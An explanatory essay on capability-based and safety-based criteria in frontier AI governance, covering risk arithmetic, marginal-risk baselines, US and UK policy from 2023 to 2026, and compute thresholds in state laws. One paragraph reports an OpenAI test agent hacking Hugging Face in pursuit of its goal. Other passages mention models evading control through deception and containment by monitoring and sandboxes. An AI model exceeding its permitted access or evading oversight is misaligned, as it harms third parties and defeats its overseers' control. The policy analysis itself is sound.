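# Capability-based and safety-based criteria in frontier AI governance

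## Two ways to judge a model: what it can do, and whether it is safe

Frontier AI governance is the body of laws, company policies and international agreements that apply to the most advanced AI models. It mainly addresses large-scale harm from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, biological weapons, and AI systems that escape human control. These rules need a test for which models to allow, and on what terms. Under a *capability-based criterion*, the decision depends on what a model can do, regardless of what its developer has done to prevent misuse or misbehaviour. Under a *safety-based criterion*, it depends on whether the risk left after the developer's precautions is acceptable. The two criteria can lead to opposite decisions about the same model, and much of the policy argument since 2023 has been about which one to use.

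### Terms

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far, so which models qualify changes over time. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) notes that an early official definition included the phrase "today's most advanced models" and that a later one dropped "today's" for this reason. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) listed Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and Grok-3 as frontier models as of March 2025, but newer models have since far surpassed all three.

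*Capability* is what a model can do when someone seriously tries to bring the ability out. *Alignment* is how closely the model's behavior follows the intentions and limits set by its developer and users. A *safeguard* makes harm less likely without removing the capability. Safeguards include training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring its use, and securing its weights, the numerical parameters needed to run a copy.

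*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that an aligned model is not necessarily safe, since engineers in safety-critical fields do not consider a system safe merely because it does what its makers intended. For example, a model that faithfully follows its user's wishes can be misused, because it will follow a criminal's wishes too. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI treats alignment as one of several separate safeguards, relying on monitoring to catch bad behaviour, alignment to make it less likely, and security to limit what a model can reach.

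*Risk* combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) takes two terms from older safety-critical industries. *Inherent risk* exists before any precautions are taken, and *residual risk* remains after them. *Marginal risk* is the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do without it.

### How the two criteria relate

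Both tests are easiest to apply to one harm at a time, such as an attack on a water utility's computers. A model too weak to help with the attack passes both, because there is no danger for safeguards to reduce. A model strong enough to help fails the capability-based test, and its developer cannot change that result without removing the ability. The model may still pass the safety-based test if its safeguards are good enough.

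The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that in 2025 multiple companies could not rule out, based on pre-release tests, that their new models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. The companies released the models with additional safeguards. A strict capability-based rule, applied with the same caution, would have kept these models off the market.

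Company policies usually combine both criteria in one rule. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels: High, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, which could create unprecedented ones. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys a system that reaches either level, and also during development if the system reaches Critical. Capability therefore determines when OpenAI needs safeguards, and it meets the requirement only if those safeguards are judged sufficient.

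Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a case from August 2026 in which the rule applied. After early tests of Astra, then an unreleased model, OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. The company had not classified Astra as Critical, but this uncertainty was enough for it to tighten network access and the protection of the weights, and to pause any work on Astra that did not meet the new controls.

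A model can also cause harm without a malicious user. Bengio and colleagues categorise malfunctions, including loss of control, separately from malicious use. In July 2026, an autonomous agent that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* cites the case as an example of how advanced models can break rules in pursuit of an assigned goal. Because OpenAI was running its own agent, even the strictest list of approved customers would not have prevented the hack.

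The remedies for this kind of failure are containment, monitoring and better alignment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company later came to rely on monitoring and sandboxes (sealed computing environments) during training, when alignment is least certain. OpenAI also believes frontier training should have no live internet access. As a model gains wider access, the company relies more on alignment and system-level controls. At each stage it asks whether the combined protections are enough for the model's "capabilities and access", which is a safety-based question with capability as one input.

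### A worked sum

Simple arithmetic shows where each kind of measure acts. Suppose that attackers attempt some serious crime a certain number of times a year, sometimes with a model's help and sometimes without it. Then:

*expected successful attacks = (attempts with the model's help × success rate with help) + (attempts without it × success rate without help)*

In this hypothetical example, attackers make twenty attempts a year. Each attempt has a 1% chance of success unaided and 5% with aid.

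| Situation | Attempts with help | Attempts without help | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model exists | 0 | 20 | 0.20 |
| Every attacker can use the model | 20 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Safeguards stop nine in ten attackers from using it | 2 | 18 | 0.28 |
| Vetting of users keeps out nine in ten attackers | 2 | 18 | 0.28 |
| Thieves copy the weights and every attacker gets them | 20 | 0 | 1.00 |

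The residual risk of 0.28 is the sum of 0.10 from two aided attempts at 5% and 0.18 from eighteen unaided attempts at 1%. The 1.00 in the second row is the inherent risk. Filters and a vetted customer list each reduce the risk to 0.28, but neither works if the model is stolen, because the thief runs it on machines where the developer can't filter or monitor its use. Refusals built into the model may not survive theft either. Ziosi and colleagues report that even techniques meant to make a model unlearn a harmful ability tend to suppress it rather than remove it, and that adversaries can bring it back by prompting or further training.

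The model's capability is the same in the last four rows, so an aided attempt succeeds 5% of the time in each. Safeguards and access limits change the number of aided attempts but not their success rate. Capability is therefore one of several inputs to risk, and a less capable model can be more dangerous than a more capable one. A model that raises the success rate only to 3% but is open to everyone leads to 0.60 successful attacks a year, more than double the 0.28 from the stronger model with its safeguards. A capability-based rule with a threshold of 4% would stop the stronger model and allow the more dangerous one.

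This calculation is crude. It holds the number of attempts fixed, although more people might try if a model can help them. With forty attempts instead of twenty, open access gives 2.00 successes a year. The calculation also ignores how bad each attack is. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuller method from cybersecurity, which breaks risk into the frequency of threats, the vulnerability of the target and the size of the loss, and assigns a range of probabilities to each. *CENTRY* (2026) goes further and defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a stated period. By that definition, risk is not a fixed property of the model, because it changes with the conditions of deployment. None of this arithmetic covers the Hugging Face case, where no attacker made an attempt.

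### Capability as a proxy for risk

Regulators use capability as a proxy for risk because a laboratory can test a model's capabilities before release, while the number of attacks and how successful they are become known only afterwards. The proxy leaves out intent (who wants to do harm), exposure (how many people and systems the model reaches) and defences (how well the targets protect themselves).

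Other industries set limits on risk directly. Koessler and colleagues cite American aviation guidance, under which failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not occur more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in ten thousand per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. A similar limit for AI might cap how much a model's instructions increase the chance that a terrorist acquires a biological weapon, but nobody can yet estimate that increase reliably.

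For that reason Koessler and colleagues recommended a compromise in 2024. Companies should decide how much risk they would accept, use that limit to identify worrying capabilities, and then base their decisions mainly on capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability fixed in advance that trigger a duty. They regarded the computing power spent on training as an even rougher proxy, fit only for a first filter. Their case has held up. In 2026 Jackson and colleagues gathered the views of 22 experts and still found no consensus on the state of the art in AI risk modelling. Unlike nuclear engineers, who can list in advance most of the ways a reactor might fail, AI developers have no such list for a model that millions of people put to unforeseen uses.

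This compromise has drawbacks. Ziosi and colleagues argue that a capability threshold mostly shows that a harm is possible and neglects the threat landscape around the model, which makes it hard to say how strong the safeguards should be. In the worked example, someone who knows only the 5% figure cannot tell whether safeguards need to stop half of the attackers or 90% of them. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* observes that a developer who ignores attackers' incentives may underestimate the likelihood of harm, while one who ignores real-world friction may overestimate its impact and how soon it will come. Capability tests also barely capture some harms; Ziosi and colleagues give the example of risks to fundamental rights.

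### Marginal risk and the dispute over its baseline

In the worked example, 0.20 attacks a year would succeed even if no model existed. Subtracting these leaves a marginal risk from the model of 0.80 attacks a year without safeguards and 0.08 with them. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general, because the absolute probability of a rare catastrophe is so hard to estimate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models from historical rates and incident reports, then estimates what the models add. The paper notes that loss-of-control scenarios have no such baseline.

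Choosing the baseline to subtract is difficult. Williams and colleagues list four options: human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reduces the choice to a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, and a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers do not consistently state which one they use.

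The choice of baseline can determine how a model is judged. Suppose, still with fictitious numbers, that a rival's unguarded model has already raised the attackers' success rate to 4%, or 0.80 successes a year. A new unguarded model that raises the rate to 5% adds 0.80 successes a year measured against the pre-AI baseline, but only 0.20 against the post-AI one. The next model raises the rate to 6%, which again adds only 0.20 against the updated post-AI baseline. The makers of both later models can truthfully report a small increase, even though expected successes have risen from 0.20 a year with no model to 1.20.

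Of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025, Williams and colleagues counted at least six that referred in some way to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic's 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. From October 2024, the company could do so whenever another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI's April 2025 framework attached more conditions. The company had to rigorously confirm the rival's position, judge that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival.

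The companies argue plausibly that one company's restraint may protect nobody if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But this holds only if attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using the two together. Williams and colleagues doubt all three conditions. Accidents are different because they increase with the number of people exposed. Loss of control is different too, because two models that each carry a 1% chance of it together carry a chance of nearly 2%. It is also hard for a company to establish that a rival's model is as capable as its own and less protected. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, it had not yet determined whether its own model had definitely crossed the relevant threshold.

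A post on the forum LessWrong, *marginal risk is bs*, objects to the concept of marginal risk as a way of justifying unacceptable risks. It argues that with three to ten frontier developers, each one's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. A commenter disputed this with an example of three developers that each have an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster. Together they make disaster 99.2% likely, and removing one lowers that only to 96%. The commenter is right about the arithmetic, but the result strengthens the post's objection to the concept, because a developer that would be 80% likely to cause a disaster on its own has a marginal risk of only about three percentage points.

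This is a strong argument against using dangerous models as the baseline, but marginal risk can still be a useful tool. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) takes roughly that position, arguing that comparison with standard tools such as internet search is useful, while comparison with every poorly safeguarded model in circulation is a slippery slope. European transport regulation also uses a relative test, which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Regulators presumably find the safety record of existing transport systems acceptable, but frontier AI has no such agreed starting point.

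A company can use a post-AI baseline to learn how much its own restraint would achieve, but the baseline doesn't show the public whether the total risk is tolerable, and no single developer controls that total. Anthropic acknowledged this difficulty in its 2025 policy. It promised that if it ever lowered its safeguards because a rival had none, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk, including its own models' share, and press the US government to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

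## How government policy moved from 2023 to spring 2026

Governments are responsible for deciding how much total risk from advanced AI to tolerate. Between October 2023 and May 2026, their policies centered on four questions: whether a model is safe, what it can do, who may have it, and which country is ahead. The main American rule of 2023 was already based on capability, and the policy that replaced it in 2025 was about national leadership, so describing the period as a shift from safety to capability fits the record poorly.

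### 2023: the Bletchley Declaration and Executive Order 14110

The first international summit on AI safety met at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. Delegations from 28 countries, including the United States and China, and from the European Union agreed on a short statement, the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They said the most capable models posed the gravest dangers, which could come from intentional misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Their main demand was about safety, and they wrote that developers of unusually powerful systems have a particularly strong responsibility to make those systems safe through testing, evaluation and other measures.

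The declaration was not binding. Its signatories encouraged developers to be open about how they would measure and reduce harmful capabilities, and left each country to write its own policies. A smaller group of governments and leading AI companies, which did not include China, met on the second day. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that they agreed on the importance of working together on safety testing.

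President Joe Biden had signed Executive Order 14110 two days before the summit opened, and it did have legal force. The official text, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), opens with eight principles. The first is that AI must be safe and secure, and others concern workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy. The duties on frontier developers, though, depended on what a model could do. Biden created a category called the *dual-use foundation model*: a large general-purpose model that performs very well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. He gave three examples:

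- making it substantially easier for non-experts to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically, against a wide range of targets
- evading human control through deception

The criterion was strictly capability-based, because a model stayed in the category even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses.

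Falling into the category had mild consequences, because the rules required companies to report but set no pass mark and gave no official the power to stop a release. Companies had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the model's weights and how they protected them. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and describe any measures they had taken to meet safety objectives. Taking such measures did not exempt a company from reporting.

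Until the Commerce Department wrote a better definition, these duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was lower, at 10^23, presumably because a small specialised model can be dangerous in biology. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report. At full speed, a cluster with that capacity would perform 10^26 operations in less than twelve days.

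Biden's order also addressed who may have the technology. He told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. He wanted the United States to lead the world in AI, but said that leadership "is not measured solely by the technological advancements our country makes" and also meant building safeguards and promoting them abroad.

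### 2024: promises in Seoul, a veto in California

The most purely safety-based text of the period came from companies. Sixteen of them, including most of the large American developers, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu.ai from China, signed commitments at a second summit in May 2024, which the British and South Korean governments announced. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in AGORA, required each company to publish thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. A company would continue to develop or deploy a model only if it judged that the residual risk would stay below its thresholds, and would not develop or deploy the model at all if no safeguard could achieve that.

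The commitments were strongly worded but voluntary, and each company chose its own thresholds and decided whether it had crossed them. A company could define its thresholds by capability, estimated risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people would use the model. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitments while applying quite different tests.

At Seoul, 27 nations also agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. This included agreeing on when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks "without appropriate mitigations", for example by helping with biological or chemical weapons. The governments thus sought to identify the level of capability at which safeguards become necessary, whereas the companies had promised to assess the risk left after safeguards.

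California's legislature then tried to turn this kind of promise into law. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), its bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if models under their control caused harm or imminent threats to public safety. Developers would also have had to be able to shut those models down. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports that the bill applied to models that took at least $100 million and 10^26 operations to train, the same computing figure Biden had used.

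Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, criticising mainly its trigger. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) warned that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where a system was used and would impose stringent standards on even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not they involved critical decisions or sensitive data.

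Both complaints assume that size is a poor measure of danger, although one implies wider coverage and the other narrower. Taken at his word, Newsom wanted a better safety-based rule, one based on a system's "actual risks". He accepted that safety protocols were necessary, said California could not wait for a catastrophe, and rejected the view that there was no problem to solve.

Newsom's argument is weaker than it looks, because the size test in SB 1047 only determined which developers had to plan for safety. Their plans could have dealt with the actual risks, including the setting in which a model operates. Newsom was right that the bill would have missed a small, dangerous model, but his veto left large models uncovered as well. In the meantime, he pointed to the federal AI Safety Institute, which was preparing guidance on national security risks, but within nine months the institute had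 been renamed and given a new mission.

### 2025: leadership becomes the aim

President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 (CounselStack, *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*). Its replacement, Executive Order 14179, followed within days and is little more than a page long. Its stated policy is to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of national security, the economy and human wellbeing (Federal Register, 2025). The order does not define a dangerous model or set a threshold or test, and it uses the word "safe" only in the title of the revoked order.

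Most of Order 14179 deals with undoing measures taken under Biden's AI order. Trump told officials to review everything agencies had done under that order and identify whatever might hinder US dominance in AI. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those measures, or propose to do so. Where that would take time, they had to grant all available exemptions in the meantime.

He also gave his advisers 180 days to write an AI Action Plan to achieve the same policy of dominance. Vice President JD Vance described the plan, while colleagues were still writing it, in a speech to the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February. He said it would avoid "an overly precautionary regulatory regime", according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). Vance told the other governments that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The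 Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU* highlighted his best-known line, that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Vance also argued that restricting the technology now would protect established companies and paralyse a promising industry, and he promised that the most powerful systems would be built in the United States with American chips.

Britain declined to sign the summit's closing statement, and three days after Vance's speech it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* connected the two events and concluded that Britain, like the United States, was turning to growth unhindered by regulation. The UK Government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025) is more ambiguous. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute's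 work "won't change". But the same announcement ruled out any focus on bias or freedom of speech and added a team to study criminal misuse, including fraud and images of child sexual abuse.

The institute's brief still covered more than crime and cyberattacks. In a letter to a parliamentary committee chair ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote that he had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from anywhere, open or closed. He added that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users, so the concern about control raised at Bletchley remained after the institute's name changed.

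On 3 June, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced in its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that the U.S. AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CIO Dive quotes Lutnick as saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". In the same statement, he said that the department would "evaluate and understand the capabilities" of U.S. and foreign AI systems. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reports that the centre would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and would look for foreign influence in adversaries' systems.

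Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, was among those who saw an opportunity in the new vocabulary. In *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps*, published in The Regulatory Review, he argued that regulators should concentrate on abilities that let attackers do things that were previously impossible, or that only a few well-resourced groups could do. He thought existing law, with modest changes, could cover deepfakes and biased decisions. Frazier expected this approach to appeal to an administration that cared about American leadership. The approach was not especially light, since it also included mandatory security testing for autonomous systems and hardware controls on some high-risk uses.

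### April 2026: Mythos forces the question

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model of the kind Frazier had in mind. It reported that the model could find, and in some cases exploit, zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in major software infrastructure. Some of the bugs had survived decades of review. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. Through an effort called Project Glasswing, it gave access to dozens of organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and Google, so that they could find and patch the flaws first. Within days, senior federal financial officials had called in the heads of major American banks to discuss what the model meant for their security.

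That account comes from *After Mythos*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants more oversight. Its central point is still hard to dispute. One company had decided on its own how to handle a tool that could endanger critical software around the world, and little in American policy would have made the next company equally careful. Anthropic's chief science officer had also said that these abilities did not come from specialised training, so rivals could expect to reach them by improving their models in general.

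Americans for Responsible Innovation drew a safety-based conclusion and called for independent review before release, in which developers would have to present structured evidence that a model was acceptably safe. The White House drafted a narrower executive order on pre-release review, centred on models' cyber capabilities. The timing and narrow subject suggest that Mythos prompted the order. The early drafts were apparently tougher than the final text, which the law firm Linklaters (2026) describes as more industry-friendly than the leaks had suggested.

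Meanwhile the government was gaining access to models by agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic were already working with officials to test unreleased models, and in May Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to provide early access for national security evaluations. That left Meta the only major American developer without such an arrangement, according to Biometric Update's *Trump's frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered*.

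Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he did not want to do anything that could impede the American lead over China. On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, which lets developers volunteer their models for early government access. Biometric Update describes the signed version as a compromise that followed a debate within the administration.

### Did policy swing from safety to capability?

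Biden's order focused on what a model could do, using computing power as a proxy. The institutes were renamed but kept testing for several of the same dangers, as a comparison of the texts shows. The last column covers only the threshold that Trump's June 2026 order uses to determine whether a model receives special attention.

| Danger | Biden's order, 2023 | UK institute, 2025 | CAISI, 2025 | Threshold in the June 2026 order |
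|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Named | Named | Named | Left out |
| Models that escape human control | Named | Named in Kyle's letter | Not among Lutnick's examples | Left out |
| Bias and discrimination | Named | Ruled out | Not among Lutnick's examples | Left out |

Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation therefore had good grounds for welcoming CAISI, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, as a continuation of the old institute's "core mission under a new name". Lutnick's list of demonstrable risks (third row of the table) was open-ended, so it did not forbid work on loss of control. But the word "demonstrable" puts that work at a disadvantage, because testers can show that a model finds software flaws far more easily than they can show that it would one day resist its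 operators. Bias is a clearer case of change, since Biden had made civil rights one of his eight principles and the British government explicitly removed bias from its institute's remit.

The largest substantive change was in developers' federal duties. From October 2023, a federal order required developers of the biggest models to report their training plans, security and test results. That order ended in January 2025, and by May 2026 the government could examine new models early only if companies consented. American developers then had fewer federal duties than they had under Biden, even though their models were far more capable. A month later, Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) argued that the Trump administration's newest moves to limit releases and exports were a shift away from its hands-off approach.

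Biden had treated safeguards as part of American leadership, but Order 14179 required officials to treat safety measures as possible obstacles to that leadership and remove any that proved to be. Mythos gave the White House a strong reason to examine models before release, but the order it drafted still could not hinder American leadership. Trump cited the race with China when he delayed the order in May, and the version he signed in June expressly barred agencies from treating early access as a licensing system.

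## Thresholds: which models and companies the rules cover

A threshold imposes a duty once a measured quantity passes a set level. Biden's order, for example, required developers to report to the government once training compute passed 10^26 operations. Passing a threshold determines which duties a developer owes, but does not make the model unlawful or unsafe. The choice of quantity matters a great deal because it affects which developers the rules cover. Legislatures have mostly chosen computing power and company revenue, which a developer knows before any testing, while developers have chosen capability in their own policies.

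### Compute

A short formula gives a good estimate of the computing power needed to train a model:

*FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the words and word fragments it learns from. The 6 comes from counting the arithmetic. When a model predicts a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more. A model with 400 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs

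*6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP*

The European Union's AI Act covers this model because it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, does not cover it because its threshold is 10^26 operations. A model with the same number of parameters would reach the European threshold after training on about 4.2 trillion tokens and the Californian threshold after about 42 trillion.

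New York and Illinois have since followed California. New York's RAISE Act originally covered only models whose compute had also cost more than $100 million, but the final version adopted California's definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that all three laws set the compute threshold at 10^26 operations and place heavier obligations on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Also in July 2026, the EU postponed many parts of its AI Act but kept the rules for general-purpose models on schedule, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

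| Law | Compute trigger | Company trigger for heavier duties | Starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | Over 10^25 | None | August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million | January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |

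The formula describes only the main training run. When governments first adopted compute thresholds, this run was generally thought to take about 99% of total training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, report newer estimates that the later stages take 10% to 20%. These stages include reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. If a model's main run takes 9 × 10^25 operations and the later stages make up 20% of the total, the total is about 1.1 × 10^26, and the model exceeds the 10^26 threshold only if the later stages count. They count under both the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

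Developers often train on text that another model generated, but neither state's definition mentions the compute used to generate it. The definitions also don't mention runs that crash and restart, or experimental techniques that fail. Ball and Ramakrishnan worried that companies could use such gaps to keep a model just under the threshold, and that regulators would then have to conduct expensive audits of training practices that wouldn't improve safety. They also feared that each state would count compute differently, but so far the states have largely avoided that problem by copying one another.

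Any fixed number also goes out of date. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research shows models above 10^26 to be especially likely to be dangerous. Supporters of SB 1047 chose the figure as a rough way to cover the generation after GPT-4. Only a handful of models exceed it now, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Most of those 200 will presumably be far from the frontier, and a small regulatory staff would have to divide its attention among all of them.

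The usual reply is that governments can change the threshold. The European Commission can revise the EU's threshold without a new act of parliament, and New York's regulators must publish any changes they recommend in yearly reports from 2028. The revenue test also reduces the problem, since small companies that cross the threshold have only the lighter duties. These measures help when the threshold is too low, but they do little about models that become dangerous without crossing it.

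### Gains that training compute does not measure

OpenAI released such a model, o1, in September 2024, shortly before Newsom vetoed SB 1047. It had learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, and it performed better the longer it ran. Many people had instead expected a much larger successor to GPT-4. A far smaller version of o1, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini.

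Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call such improvements *non-model gains* because they don't come from a better base model. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, which has a stake in how far rules for models extend, but their examples come from many developers.

*Inference gain* comes from using more compute when the model answers. One technique let a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters perform about as well as larger reasoning models such as o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 outperformed Gemini 3, generally the stronger model, on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

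*Systems gain* comes from the tools and software around a model. Google's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent of its type to discover a zero-day vulnerability. Outsiders can build such systems too, and once somebody knows how, the method spreads freely. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex system around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

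*Asset gain* comes from restricted resources that the developer and its testers lack, such as classified data on software flaws or enhanced pathogens, so its size is hard to estimate. Goemans and colleagues cite earlier research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have. A gain of that size would make the 400-billion-parameter model perform, in one narrow field, as if its training had taken 3.6 × 10^28 operations, though the training compute counted under the law might hardly change.

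A reasonable reply is that the base model still limits what the additions can achieve. Big Sleep and many other well-known demonstrations used models at or near the frontier, and training compute is a fair guide to which models those are. Goemans and colleagues accept that rules for models remain necessary, but they worry that as cheap models improve, more people can gain dangerous abilities even if the best performance stays at the frontier. The two positions are compatible, because a compute threshold can identify the companies that regulators should watch even though it gives poor grounds for treating every model below it as harmless.

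New York's law does not cover some of these gains. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers. So a firm that turned someone else's model into a far better hacking tool would have no duties as a developer under the act. Goemans and colleagues would make such a firm partly responsible for evaluating and reducing the risk. They concede that most products built on frontier models add nothing dangerous, and that finding the few that do would be hard.

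Today's models mostly stay fixed after training, but researchers are working on models that keep learning while people use them. If they succeed, regulators will have to decide whether all the compute used to run such a model counts as training compute. If it does, almost any popular model of this kind would eventually exceed a training-compute threshold.

### Company size and the case for regulating developers

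Revenue is a secondary criterion in the three state laws. In Illinois, a frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Counting affiliates stops a rich company from avoiding the duties of a large developer by putting its models in a small subsidiary. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model. From January 2028, a large one must also pay for a yearly independent audit and, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains, write and follow a safety framework.

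A revenue threshold is attractive because accountants already measure revenue and because it spares start-ups. But revenue is a better measure of what a company can afford than of the danger its models pose. A well-funded laboratory that sells nothing could train the world's most capable model and still face only the lighter duties.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would decide coverage mainly by company, using spending as the test. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. This would cover a laboratory that spends that much but has no revenue. It would also cover a company's small reasoning models along with its large ones, without anyone having to count computing operations. They expect the companies at the frontier to change more slowly than the models.

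They also argue that many of the dangers come from the developer as an organisation rather than from any single model. A developer might guard an algorithmic secret so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds powerful models of its own. It might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Two of its models might be dangerous only in combination, such as a highly capable agent with no sensitive biological data and a weaker model that has some. American law already regulates banks as organisations, because a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. Drug regulation focuses on the product, because little that a manufacturer does after a medicine leaves the factory is likely to make it more dangerous.

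However, Goemans and colleagues note that company-based rules work poorly for open-weight models, which anyone can modify after release, and for development spread among many small groups. Strict entry requirements could protect incumbents, and internal safety procedures could become a formality. Newsom's complaint about SB 1047 applies even more strongly here, because a small, specialised biological model would almost certainly cost less than $1 billion and fall outside the rule.

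The state laws are a hybrid. Training compute determines which companies they cover, but the duties extend to how a company secures unreleased weights, how it governs itself, and what risks arise when its own staff use its models. This includes much of what Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted, and they considered such hybrids promising. One weakness of the compute trigger remains, because the safety framework has to cover only the company's frontier models. It can therefore leave out a small reasoning model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, even when a very large company makes it.

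### Capability levels in company policies

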